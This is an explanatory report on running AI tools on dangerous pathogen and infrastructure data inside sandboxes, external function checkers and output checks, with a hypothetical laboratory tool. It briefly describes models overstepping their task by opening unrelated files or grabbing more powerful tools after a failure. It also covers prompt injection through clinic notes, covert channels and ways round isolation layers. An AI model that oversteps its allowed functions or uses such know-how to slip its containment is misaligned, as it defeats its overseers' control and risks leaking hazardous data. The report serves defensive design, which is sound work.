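# Sandboxed, Function-Restricted AI in Biosecurity and Critical Infrastructure

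## What is a sandboxed, function-restricted AI deployment?

A sandboxed, function-restricted AI deployment is a way to run an AI system on information too dangerous to share freely. The organisation that holds the information places the system in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a program inside it can read, change or contact. Software outside the model restricts the system to a short list of approved operations (function restriction), and a person or a program inspects each result before it leaves (an output check). The arrangement mainly interests organisations that keep pathogen data and operators of power stations, waterworks and other critical infrastructure.

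These organisations face a dilemma. AI can find patterns that staff miss in large collections of records. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US National Academies report, describes models that continuously monitor genomic data and pick out unusual patterns that may mean a new pathogen is circulating. It also says that HealthMap, a system that filters public reports for signs of disease, identified early Covid-19 cases in China as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. The operator of a power plant might hope AI could do something similar with years of sensor readings and maintenance logs.

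But a model that can read the records and answer any question can also reveal them. The risk comes from open generation, meaning output that is unrestricted in form and content, such as prose, code or biological sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) lists other factors that affect how much harm follows, including the user's expertise and intent, access to laboratory tools and materials, and the safeguards in place. The trials it reviews suggest that AI has so far helped novices more with information than with laboratory work. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' completion of laboratory tasks. A 2026 study of computer-based tasks found that novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The laboratory result offers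 a data holder little reassurance, because the models tested are now more than a year old and because a data holder has to guard information.

### A laboratory tool with three functions

A hypothetical public-health laboratory keeps restricted pathogen records: genetic sequences, the place and date of each sample, and free-text notes from the clinics that sent the samples. Its AI tool reads these records and has three functions. It compares a submitted sequence with a hazard list and returns "match" or "no match". It counts the records that meet a criterion the laboratory has approved in advance, such as infections of one type in one region in a given month. It also flags unusual cases by record number so that staff can review the files. The tool does not write reports, answer general questions about biology or propose sequences.

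The functions have real counterparts. Most large companies that make DNA to order already screen each order against "sequences of concern", according to the National Academies, and flagging unusual cases is ordinary disease surveillance on a small scale. A plain database can often do the counting, but a model is useful when the criterion has to be checked against clinics' notes, whose wording varies from doctor to doctor.

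### The four restrictions

Four separate restrictions make up the arrangement:

- **Who may use the system.** The laboratory gives accounts only to people whose identity, and where needed purpose, it has verified (managed access). Its own epidemiologists might have all three functions and a partner hospital only the comparison.
- **Where the system runs.** The model and the records sit together on machines that the laboratory controls, with no open route to the internet.
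- **Which functions it performs.** Software outside the model accepts the three approved requests and refuses everything else. A written instruction telling the model to stick to its job doesn't count, because its force depends on the model following it.
- **What may leave.** A match result, a number or a list of record numbers can go out after a check. The records themselves stay.

An organisation can have any of these controls without the others, so a general assurance that a system is "secure" is worth little. A laboratory might vet its users carefully but let them chat freely with the model, or cut every network connection but let staff take home anything the model has printed.

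The restriction on what may leave the sandbox is the easiest to underrate, since a harmless-looking reply can carry information. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) describes an early case from a shared computer system at MIT. Multics at first warned users who put a nonexistent person on a file's access list. Its designers soon noticed that anyone could type in a name and learn from the presence or absence of a warning whether that person was a registered user.

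The more familiar ways of offering an AI model leave most of these controls loose, or put them in someone else's hands.

| | Who may use it | Where it runs | Functions | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Almost anyone | The provider's servers | Open generation, minus what the provider blocks | Any answer that passes the provider's filters |
| Hosted API | Customers, sometimes after vetting | The provider's servers | Whatever the provider offers, broad or narrow | Any answer that passes the provider's filters |
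| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy | Anywhere | Anything the holder can make the model do | Everything |
| Sandboxed, function-restricted system | Verified users | An isolated environment under the data holder's control | An approved list | Checked results |

An API lets users query a hosted model without receiving the model itself, and it can be quite restrictive. The National Academies committee heard from vaccine researchers who wanted to use the API of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, for work on an mpox vaccine. The developers had planned to block certain viral sequences, and the researchers waited several weeks for access. Narrow functions can therefore burden legitimate users too. For data holders, the larger problem is that they must send their data to the provider, while the model stays on the provider's side. This makes a hosted API unsuitable for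 a laboratory whose records may not leave the building.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An analysis cited by Chan and colleagues examined in detail 57 leading biological AI tools (models trained on biological data to give predictions, insights or designs) and found that 61.5 per cent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Safeguards built into a downloadable model may not last. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data, but another team later restored a modest part of the missing capability with further training. Downloadable models also help data holders protect their data, because they can run the models in a sandbox without sending any records to the developer.

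### Three meanings of "sandbox"

In this report, "sandbox" has its computer security meaning of a restriction on what an untrusted program may do and access. AI researchers and regulators use the word in two other senses.

One kind of sandbox is built for testing. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines an AI sandbox as a controlled and instrumented setting for evaluating a system under bounded risk. The definition covers isolated computers, simulators and supervised field trials. In one example, a warehouse robot's real controller and gripper work with a simulated warehouse, and a relay intervenes if contact becomes too forceful. Such a sandbox produces evidence, and the paper proposes a framework for measuring how much that evidence supports. The laboratory's sandbox, by contrast, has to keep working on live records every day, long after testing has ended.

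The other is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised legal trial. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. Under the European Union's AI Act, it means "a controlled framework set up by a competent authority", in which a company develops and tests an innovative system for a limited time under an agreed plan. When Marcelin wrote in April 2026, Spain had gone furthest, with a sandbox that opened in 2025 and took in 12 high-risk AI systems. The Act originally required every member state to have at least one sandbox operating, alone or jointly, by 2 August 2026. The EU has since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the deadline is now 2 August 2027, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

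A regulatory sandbox does not have to isolate the system being tested. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes testing under conditions as close to the real world as possible, which is nearly the opposite of isolation. One project can still use all three kinds of sandbox. The laboratory could first test its tool on invented records, then settle legal questions in a national regulatory sandbox, and then run the tool in a security sandbox for as long as the records stay dangerous. Passing the legal trial would show little about whether the isolation works because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a regulatory sandbox cannot supply technical validation on its own.

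### Five sources of harm

What counts as harm depends on the organisation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security engineers still use, sorts violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and denial of its use to authorised users. The laboratory's main concern is release. At a power plant, a changed setting or a frozen screen may be worse than a leak. In both settings, harm can start in five ways.

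A malicious user has a valid account and wants what the tool protects. They might use permitted questions to piece together the contents of the hazard list. Anderson (1972) explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, that this threat differs from a break-in because the usual defences put a barrier around the system and its users together, and the malicious user is already inside it.

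Hostile text in the input can do damage even when every user is honest. The laboratory's tool reads notes written by outside clinics, and a note could contain a sentence that the model follows as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Singh and colleagues treat indirect prompt injection, which arrives through tools and retrieved documents, as a separate route of attack.

A model can act outside its instructions even when nobody is attacking it. While looking for unusual cases, it might try to open files unrelated to the task or contact a service that nobody mentioned. The cause may be a badly worded goal or something in the model's training, and the laboratory may never find out which. An external list of functions helps because it works the same way whatever the cause.

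Staff may also accept an accidental error. The tool could return "no match" for a dangerous sequence, or miss the first cases of an outbreak, and a busy epidemiologist would move on. This can happen even when every access control works perfectly. The National Academies committee warns that current screening methods may not detect every sequence of concern, partly because it is hard to infer what a novel design does. Isolating the tool does not prevent these errors, and terse answers may make them harder to catch, since "no match" gives the reader no reasoning to question.

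An insider or intruder can bypass the tool by copying the records, the hazard list or the model weights directly. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, so safeguards built into the model offer less protection against them. A sandbox may also make a more attractive target because it gathers the data and the model in one place. Anderson noted in 1972 that concentration made shared computers unusually attractive targets.

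### Least privilege and complete mediation

All attempts to contain these harms share two design rules. Least privilege means that every program and user gets only the access the task requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every request is authorized, even those that look familiar.

Both rules took shape in the early 1970s, when people with different clearances began to share one machine. Anderson and his panel proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. In an informal memo, *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, Saltzer (1973) credited least privilege to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency, presumably the Daniel J. Edwards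 of that agency who sat on Anderson's panel. Saltzer included both rules in the five design principles he published in 1974. A year later, Saltzer and Schroeder included them in a list of eight and called the every-request rule "complete mediation".

Under least privilege, the laboratory's comparison function could read the hazard list but not the clinics' notes, and its counting function could read records but not change them. If hostile text misdirects the model during a count, the model cannot alter a record. Saltzer wanted designers to remove unnecessary connections and make potential ones impossible too.

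Complete mediation is hard to maintain because checking takes time, which tempts engineers to store the result of one check and reuse it. If a partner hospital's approval lapses at noon, a stored "yes" could let the hospital keep counting records all afternoon. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about such shortcuts. They also extended complete mediation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance.

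The same literature describes a forerunner of function restriction, Saltzer and Schroeder's "protected subsystem". This is a set of programs and data in which only those programs can access the data, and outsiders can call the programs only at set entry points. The laboratory's three functions are entry points of this kind. Anderson's panel had earlier judged a secure query system feasible on the machines of 1972, provided that users could use only the query facilities and could not write their own programs. But the panel found that no existing product could give certifiable protection on systems open to general programming. One operating system it examined had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

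A large language model is much harder to inspect than that operating system was, and open generation gives users something like the freedom of general programming. This is the main reason for keeping the guard outside the model, in software that people can read and test. Anderson also warned that whoever builds or maintains the query system could plant a hidden way past its controls. That warning still applies, so those people need clearance too.

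Neither rule determines whether an authorised answer is safe to give. A user may be entitled to ask for a count, and the software may check the request properly, but the number could still expose a single patient or outbreak. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised that someone allowed to see only statistics might work out individual entries from them, but their tutorial does not cover that problem.

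## How is an AI system isolated?

Isolation determines what a program can reach after something goes wrong inside it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a sandboxing protocol for testing AI agents (models that call tools repeatedly to reach a goal). It separates three kinds of controls: those on which tools the model may use, those that stop it from taking over the host computer, and those on what it can contact over a network. As with the four restrictions on the laboratory's tool, strengthening one does little to strengthen the others.

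### From process permissions to an air gap

Levels of isolation differ largely in how they separate a program from the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file or send a message, a program must make a request to the kernel, known as a "system call". A bug in how the kernel handles one of these calls can give the program control of the whole computer. The middle levels in this table add more and more barriers between the program and the host's kernel, and the last two remove the shared computer and then the network.

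| Level | What it shares with the outside | What a fault in the shared part exposes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process permissions | The host's kernel, minus the calls that the rules block | Everything on the computer | Tuning the rules for each program |
| Container | The host's kernel | The computer and every other container on it | Prompt kernel patching |
| Container with its own kernel layer | A small set of the host's system calls | The computer, if the layer fails as well | Slower file access, some incompatible software |
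| Virtual machine | The software that runs it, its simulated devices and the processor | The computer and its other virtual machines | Memory, and a second operating system to patch |
| Separate hardware | Network, storage and administrators | Whatever the network and the administrators' accounts can reach | A machine that nobody else can use |
| Air gap | Removable media, suppliers and staff | Whatever someone carries in or out | Manual transfers and late updates |

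With process permissions, the program runs on an ordinary computer and the kernel blocks some of its requests. The laboratory could let its comparison program open the hazard list and no other file. This slows the program very little. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a tool for confining the code that AI agents run, sets a target of starting in under 10 milliseconds and running at nearly full speed. The weakness is that the same kernel enforces the rules and handles the program's requests. gVisor, an open-source isolation project, describes a program confined this way as "only one system call away from host compromise". The owner must also tailor the rules to the program, and may find it impossible to write a safe set if the program depends on a very broad system call.

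A container gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. Because containers don't have their own kernels, one computer can usually run more containers than virtual machines (*Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines*, 2026). The drawback, as Ghosh (2026) notes in *Tracekit Box*, is that a kernel bug affects every container on the host.

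Containers can affect each other even when nothing is broken. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) tested one program for 80 minutes, adding a memory-intensive neighbour every ten minutes, up to seven. In an ordinary container the program slowed down as neighbours were added, while in a small virtual machine it started slowly but then ran at a steady speed. This also matters for secrecy, because a program that can detect how busy its neighbours are can in principle receive a signal from them. Security engineers call a path that passes information through a medium not meant to carry it a covert channel.

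gVisor adds a kernel layer to a container. It answers the program's system calls with its own code, written from scratch in a different language from Linux, and makes only a small set of calls to the host itself. An attacker would have to break both kernels, which share no code. Software that needs a feature the gVisor developers have not rebuilt won't run. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which reports on a healthcare deployment, puts the cost at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection, trivial beside the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds that the model took to respond. Reading files in sequence was 20 to 40 per cent slower. The healthcare agents hardly noticed, but a laboratory tool that reads thousands of clinic notes to produce one count might.

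Large models raise a further problem because they usually run on graphics processors. According to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, gVisor relays graphics operations to the host's drivers. The sandbox therefore still shares those drivers with the host, regardless of how gVisor handles ordinary system calls.

A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor manages its access to the real computer. Traditional virtual machines use a lot of memory, but newer "microVMs" leave out most of the simulated devices. One microVM, Firecracker, has about 3 megabytes of memory overhead, compared with 131 for the older QEMU, according to Colyer's summary, *Firecracker* (2020). Colyer gives Firecracker's start-up time as 100 to 150 milliseconds. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured 2.4 seconds, compared with 0.57 for a Docker container and 0.68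 for gVisor, but that paper presents a rival product, and its figure and Colyer's may not cover the same steps. Either Firecracker start-up time is acceptable for a laboratory that starts its tool once a day.

A virtual machine's protection depends on how it is built. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that the code simulating a device can be more complicated than a simple system call, and just as open to attack. gVisor's developers have an interest in saying so, but Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, also endorses the conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. The order of the table is therefore a rule of thumb. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but finds it much harder to compare microVMs with some other tools that share a kernel, because the answer depends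 on the attack.

gVisor's developers say that any code on a computer may be able to exploit flaws in the processor, even from inside a virtual machine. Software can't fully fix this problem, but separate hardware removes it, because a dedicated computer has no other workloads to spy on. But the computer may sit idle for much of the day, which is expensive when it contains graphics processors, and it still needs administrators and usually a network.

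### Urenco's air gap

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. It stops every attack that needs a connection, but people still have to carry data in and out. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) gives two ordinary reasons: updating the built-in software of a device on an isolated network, and fetching logs so that specialists elsewhere can diagnose a fault. OT (operational technology) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. WaterISAC's *New NIST Guide for OT Environments*, written for water utilities, says that eliminating USB storage isn't practical even with an air gap.

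Urenco, a uranium-enrichment company based in the UK, divides its plants into zones according to risk, but files have to cross between them for maintenance and engineering. Dan Mosca, its head of OT cybersecurity, calls removable media and visiting devices "unavoidable conduits between secure and less-trusted domains". This account comes from an article in the energy trade magazine POWER by Simon Giddings, a regional sales manager at OPSWAT, which sold Urenco the scanning system he praises.

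Urenco used to rely on manual checks. Staff walked USB drives across large sites, scanned them again at several checkpoints and documented each step for auditors. Contractors brought laptops that varied in security, and somebody had to validate each one. Procedures also differed between sites. Urenco then set up standard checkpoints at all its facilities, where a scanning system treats each file as untrusted and inspects it in several ways before releasing it. Urenco is now adding a transfer system in which a supervisor approves files.

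Giddings says that the old checks had also prevented incidents, and he doesn't give the number of infected files caught before or after the change, so we can't tell from the article whether the new system stops more attacks. The article is much better evidence that files cross the air gap all the time. Mosca says they do, and NIST and WaterISAC, which don't sell scanners, describe the same traffic, so an air gap needs staff to control what crosses it.

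An AI system would add to the traffic, with model files going in and results coming out. Scanning helps less with a model file than with an ordinary file, because a scanner can look for hostile code but can't show how the model will behave.

### Closing the remaining routes

Isolation weaker than an air gap leaves more routes to close. Ghosh points out that a coding agent needs a network, credentials and a way to hand back its work, and that it can do harm through each of them. His open-source system, Tracekit Box, is an early version from a small firm, but it shows how far each route can be narrowed.

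**Network requests.** Default-deny networking starts with no permitted connections and adds exceptions one at a time. Ghosh gives the virtual machine no network card. Instead, a program on the host receives each request and checks its destination against a list. If the destination is unlisted, the request waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. The hypothetical laboratory could keep its list empty because the model and records are on the same machines. A list limits whom the agent can contact, but not what it sends them. A permitted service that fetches files for its users might pass the data on to another destination.

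A filter also has to cover every channel, or an attacker will use the one it misses. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined four popular open-source agents and found that only one, NemoClaw, filtered the network this thoroughly.

**Stored credentials.** Anything that takes over a program in the sandbox can use the passwords and access keys stored there. A short-lived credential limits the damage because a stolen copy soon stops working, but software can copy a database in seconds, well before a ten-minute credential expires. Ghosh's system never puts the real key in the virtual machine. The agent holds a placeholder, which the host replaces with the real key in requests to the one service that accepts it. A stolen placeholder is useless, but a hijacked agent can still send harmful requests to that service for as long as it runs.

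**Installed packages and shared tools.** Software packages from a public site contain code written by strangers, so an operator can keep a read-only store of approved versions inside the boundary. Tools need similar protection. Pirch and colleagues describe how a malicious add-on can replace a trusted tool, so that the agent runs the wrong program when it calls the tool by name. They recommend a register of tools that nothing can change at run time. They also found that IronClaw, an agent designed for security, sandboxes the tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through a separate server. A tool outside the boundary uses its own permissions, which may be much broader than the model's.

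**Data and logs.** The laboratory's counting function already has read-only access to the records, and Ghosh applies the same restriction to the system disk. Temporary changes outside the working folder disappear when the job ends, along with anything an intruder has planted there. Read-only access doesn't prevent copying. Logs can also leak data, because they often hold the model's intermediate steps and the contents of files it has opened. A laboratory that guards its pathogen records can still leak them by sending its logs to an outside monitoring service. The logs belong inside the boundary, somewhere the model can't edit them.

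Staff who are allowed to carry files out can take the wrong ones, by mistake or on purpose. Urenco requires a supervisor's approval, so a second person would have to make the same mistake or join in the theft.

### One-way links

A one-way link has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software error can make it carry traffic backwards. One-way links are used mainly in infrastructure. In January 2026, eight agencies from seven countries, led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), issued *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology (OT)* (2026), describes its eight principles as goals rather than minimum requirements. Waterfall, which sells one-way hardware, says in *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* that the guidance heavily favours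 a "push-only" design, in which the plant sends data out and accepts no unsolicited connections. One-way hardware can enforce such a design.

A power plant could use a one-way link to send sensor readings to an AI system on its office network. The AI could then look for early signs of a failing pump, but neither it nor anyone who hijacked it could send a command back over the link. The link protects the equipment but doesn't keep the readings secret, since they are now on the office network.

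The pathogen laboratory has the opposite priority. It would point the link inwards, so that new sequences could enter but records could not leave through it. Its results would need a separate exit with an output check, and attackers would target that exit. The NCSC has also issued advice on moving data between systems with different levels of security, a long-standing practice in defence and intelligence according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*.

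### Confidential computing

The levels of isolation mostly keep the program from harming anything outside it. An administrator of an ordinary host can still read the memory of everything running on it. Confidential computing uses processor features to hide a virtual machine's memory from the host's operating system and administrators. Arm, AMD and Intel all offer versions. With it, the laboratory could rent computers without trusting the rental company's staff with its records while they are being processed.

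The processor can also produce a signed fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine started with, a process called attestation. A partner hospital could check the fingerprint before sending any sample records. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the fingerprint doesn't prove that an agent is honest or that nobody has compromised the software since it started.

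The hardware does not hide everything from the host. The host still decides when the virtual machine runs, and a program that colludes with the host could encode information in the timing of its requests. Data on disk needs its own encryption and protection against tampering, including someone quietly restoring an old copy. The security guarantees exclude physical attacks on the machine, and the host can refuse to run the program.

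Confidential computing hardware hides the contents of memory but doesn't check the model's answers, which is a more basic gap for a restricted AI tool. It wouldn't stop the model from printing the hazard list to a user who should only get "match" or "no match".

Airlock tries to close part of this gap with two hidden virtual machines, one for the agent and one for a guard that checks every file and network request, keeps the credentials and writes the log. If the agent takes over its own operating system, it still has no control over the guard. This comes close to the "reference monitor" that Anderson's panel wanted in 1972, although the guard includes a whole kernel, which is a lot of code to analyse completely. In tests, bandwidth between the two machines was 51 to 70 per cent lower than over an ordinary connection inside one machine, while small messages and file access slowed by less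 than 15 per cent. These figures are estimates because the team used a development board that only approximates the real hardware. Abdollahi and colleagues expect a limited effect on typical agent tasks, which spend little time moving large files.

### Running the model inside the boundary

A vendor that hosts a model receives the text of each question and any records attached to it, and the contract determines how long the vendor keeps them. If the laboratory runs the model on its own machines, prompts might instead be exposed through its administrators and logs. This is usually an improvement, but only if the laboratory has considered who can read the logs.

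A laboratory that runs its model locally also loses some of the provider's services. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed evidence from four commercial vendors on twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models. A major provider already had the underlying technology in production for fifteen of them. This count does not measure how well the technology resists attack, and the paper found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Many of the mechanisms depend on the provider's platform, so they are less effective when a customer runs an open model locally. The laboratory therefore has to supply its own monitoring.

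Customers who stay in the cloud also have to configure their sandboxes correctly. Prasakis reports that Amazon's cloud division runs its Lambda and Fargate services on Firecracker microVMs, and that E2B and Vercel offer microVMs for AI agents. These microVMs isolate a customer's program from the host and from other customers, but they don't protect a folder the customer attaches by mistake. gVisor's developers explain that an attacker who takes over a program inside a sandbox gets whatever access the owner gave the sandbox, and that the owner has to set the network rules separately.

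Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use AI coding agents and found that fewer than 40 per cent ran them in a sandbox. The survey was informal and drew on Prasakis's own contacts and student forums, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere. Still, it suggests that people don't use awkward tools. If a laboratory's secure system is slow or unpleasant, staff may paste notes into a public chatbot instead.

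Cloud and local models also differ greatly in how they are updated. A vendor can replace a cloud model overnight, which brings improvements but may undo the customer's testing. A local model stays the same until someone carries in a new one. This helps when staff have validated the tool, but the model's knowledge stops at the end of its training. It won't recognise the name of a pathogen first described last month unless someone adds it to the model's reference data. The software around the model also needs updates. gVisor's developers advise operators to keep the kernel and the processor's built-in software up to date, and isolation makes this slower.

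The laboratory can update different parts of the system at different rates. Its hazard list is a small file that a biologist can read, so staff could bring in a new version every week. Security patches come from known suppliers, and staff can install them after a scan and a short trial. A new model is a huge file that nobody can read, and the laboratory would need to retest all three functions before relying on it.

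## How is an AI system held to approved functions?

Isolation limits what the laboratory's tool can reach, but the records and the hazard list must be in the sandbox with it. Restricting the tool to approved functions therefore depends on software outside the model, here called the checker, which decides whether each function call may run.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an epidemiologist types, "How many salmonella infections did clinics in the north report in March?" The request goes through seven steps:

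1. The model turns the question into a proposed function call. It names the counting function and fills in three arguments: salmonella, north and March 2026. The model can't run the function itself, so the call is only text at this stage.
2. The checker looks for the function's name on the approved list. If the name isn't there, the request ends.
3. The checker tests the arguments. Each one has to come from a set that the laboratory has approved, such as its 12 regions.
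4. The checker looks up the user's rights. It takes her identity from her login, because the model might get it wrong. A partner hospital that may use only the comparison would stop here.
5. The checker takes one query from her budget of, say, 40 counts a day. The budget exists because many small answers can add up to a large disclosure.
6. The function runs and counts the matching records.
7. After the output check, the user receives a number. The log keeps the question, the call and the checker's decision.

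Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, add that software should convert arguments to one standard form before testing them, because a rule written for "March" might otherwise miss "03". *SMCP* (2026), a proposal for connecting models to tools more securely, also places the decision before execution and lets the checker attach conditions to an approval. The laboratory could, for example, require the function to round its counts.

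Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put the checker and find a recurring trade-off. A checker close to the model can see what the user is trying to do, but other software may bypass it. One close to the data is much harder to bypass but may see only which account is making the request. The researchers recommend several layers of checks. The laboratory could check each call when the model proposes it and again in the database, where the counting function's account is read-only. The second check would still apply if a programmer later built a shortcut around the first.

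The checker should be ordinary code wherever possible. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system in which code compares every call with a plan and sends only the suspicious ones to a second AI model. That makes sense for an agent with hundreds of tools. The laboratory's system has only three functions, so the laboratory can write rules for every call and send unusual ones to a person, who is less likely than a second model to be misled by the text that misled the first.

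### Why an instruction in the prompt is no substitute

Telling a language model to "only compare, count and flag" would be much simpler but unreliable, because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell which parts carry authority. Pirch and colleagues found that the instruction files of the agents they studied work as suggestions, which later text can override. They compare the model to the user of an operating system and the software around it to the kernel. An operating system enforces limits on which files each user can open, rather than relying on users to follow instructions.

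Developers can train models to give more weight to trusted instructions. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the underlying problem is architectural and a better prompt won't remove it. Surapani and colleagues point out that a failure rate of a few per cent may be tolerable in a model's prose but not in irreversible actions, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

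Models also overreach when nobody is attacking them. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after a temporary failure. If the laboratory's count timed out, a model with access to a "read all records" function might well try that next. Written instructions are still useful, because a model given the rules will propose fewer calls that the checker has to refuse.

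### A narrow interface or a narrow model

The laboratory can put either a general language model or a narrow model behind the same three functions. The general model could write an essay or a program, but the checker accepts only three kinds of call. The narrow model can only search, classify or score. A classifier for clinic notes, for example, might have only two possible outputs, "mentions travel" and "doesn't mention travel".

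The general model is more flexible. It handles wording that nobody foresaw, and staff can describe a new criterion in a sentence instead of collecting labelled examples and training another classifier. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers an assistant that finds and moves files on a computer. It concludes that fixing the assistant's commands in advance shifts most of the work to the people who design them, and that the assistant mostly loses its ability to search by meaning.

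Neither design is always more accurate. Comparing sequences is a search problem, so dedicated search software suits it best. A general model is better at recognizing travel in a note that says a patient "just got back from her sister's in Lisbon" without using the word "travel". For a common question with plenty of labelled examples, a small classifier may do just as well. The laboratory has to test both on its own notes to find out which is more accurate there.

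Narrow models are easier to test because they can go wrong in fewer ways. Staff could run a classifier on 5,000 notes that people have already read and count the cases it misses. The best argument for the general model is that testers can concentrate on the interface. If the counting function accepts 30 infections, 12 regions and 60 months, there are 21,600 valid calls, and a computer can try them all. The model might still pick the wrong call, because there are too many possible questions to test.

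The difference between a general model and a narrow one matters most if the restrictions fail. An intruder who gets past the checker can ask a general model to summarise the records, explain them or write a program that copies them, whereas a classifier can only classify. A narrow model therefore gives an intruder less help, but it isn't harmless. A scoring model can help someone who already has candidates to rank, and the records may be exposed in other ways.

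*No More, No Less* (2026) proposes a middle way, in which software limits how much of a general model's internal capability each request can use. Lower settings make the model itself weaker. The highest setting gives access to the original model, so the protection depends on how well that setting is controlled.

The laboratory can also combine the two designs. A general model can turn the epidemiologist's question into a call without seeing any records, while narrow models process the records wherever they can. A general model would then read notes only when a classifier isn't good enough, and software would restrict its answers.

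### Forcing an answer into a format

Constrained decoding is the usual way to restrict those answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The software removes every token that would break the required format, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and picks from the tokens that are left. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the model can't produce anything else, whatever instructions the note contains.

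The rescaling can hide uncertainty. Suppose the model has to determine whether a barely legible note mentions travel. With no restriction on its answers, it would give "unclear" a probability of 90 per cent, "yes" 6 and "no" 4. If the format excludes "unclear", the software rescales "yes" to 60 per cent and "no" to 40, and the epidemiologist probably gets a "yes" that looks as reliable as any other. Adding "unclear" to the permitted answers and sending those notes to a person solves this problem, but it doesn't help when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer.

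A valid answer can also do harm. A record number in the correct format may point to the wrong patient, and a correct count can reveal more than it should. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a call to an email function that passes every type check even though the message body contains customer data from a different task. Formats with a free-text "comments" field are especially weak because the model can put anything there, so the laboratory's three functions have no such field.

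### Hostile documents

Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, distinguish direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker supplies material that the model reads while working for someone else. The clinics' notes expose the laboratory to the indirect form. If a note contains an instruction to list other patients' records, the epidemiologist never sees it, and the resulting request reaches the checker from her account.

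Surapani and colleagues describe this as a problem of authority. The clinic is allowed to send notes but not to give orders. However, the model has the epidemiologist's permissions, so if it follows an order in a note, it does so with those permissions. The harm depends much more on what the model can do at that moment than on how clever the text is. Filters meant to recognise hostile text have proved unreliable, and Chhabra and colleagues cite tests in which attackers who adapted to eight defences got through about half the time.

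A better approach is to assume that untrusted text will sometimes fool the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the rule that once a model has read such text, the text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to build this rule into a system.

| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile note could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing to the model, which doesn't read it |
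| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its steps before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a step, such as the text of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Change the answer for that one note |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads but has no tools | Change material that the planner passes on unseen |
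| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on the untrusted data | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | As much as before, since the pattern guards against hostile prompts |

The first and third patterns suit the laboratory best. A model can select the counting function without seeing any notes, and separate copies can then each read one note and answer "yes", "no" or "unclear". A hostile note could make the total wrong by one, but an attacker who controls a clinic could already do that by inventing a patient.

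### CaMeL and its successors

Tasks that nobody can specify in advance need a more elaborate design. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In CaMeL, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns the information the program requests. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

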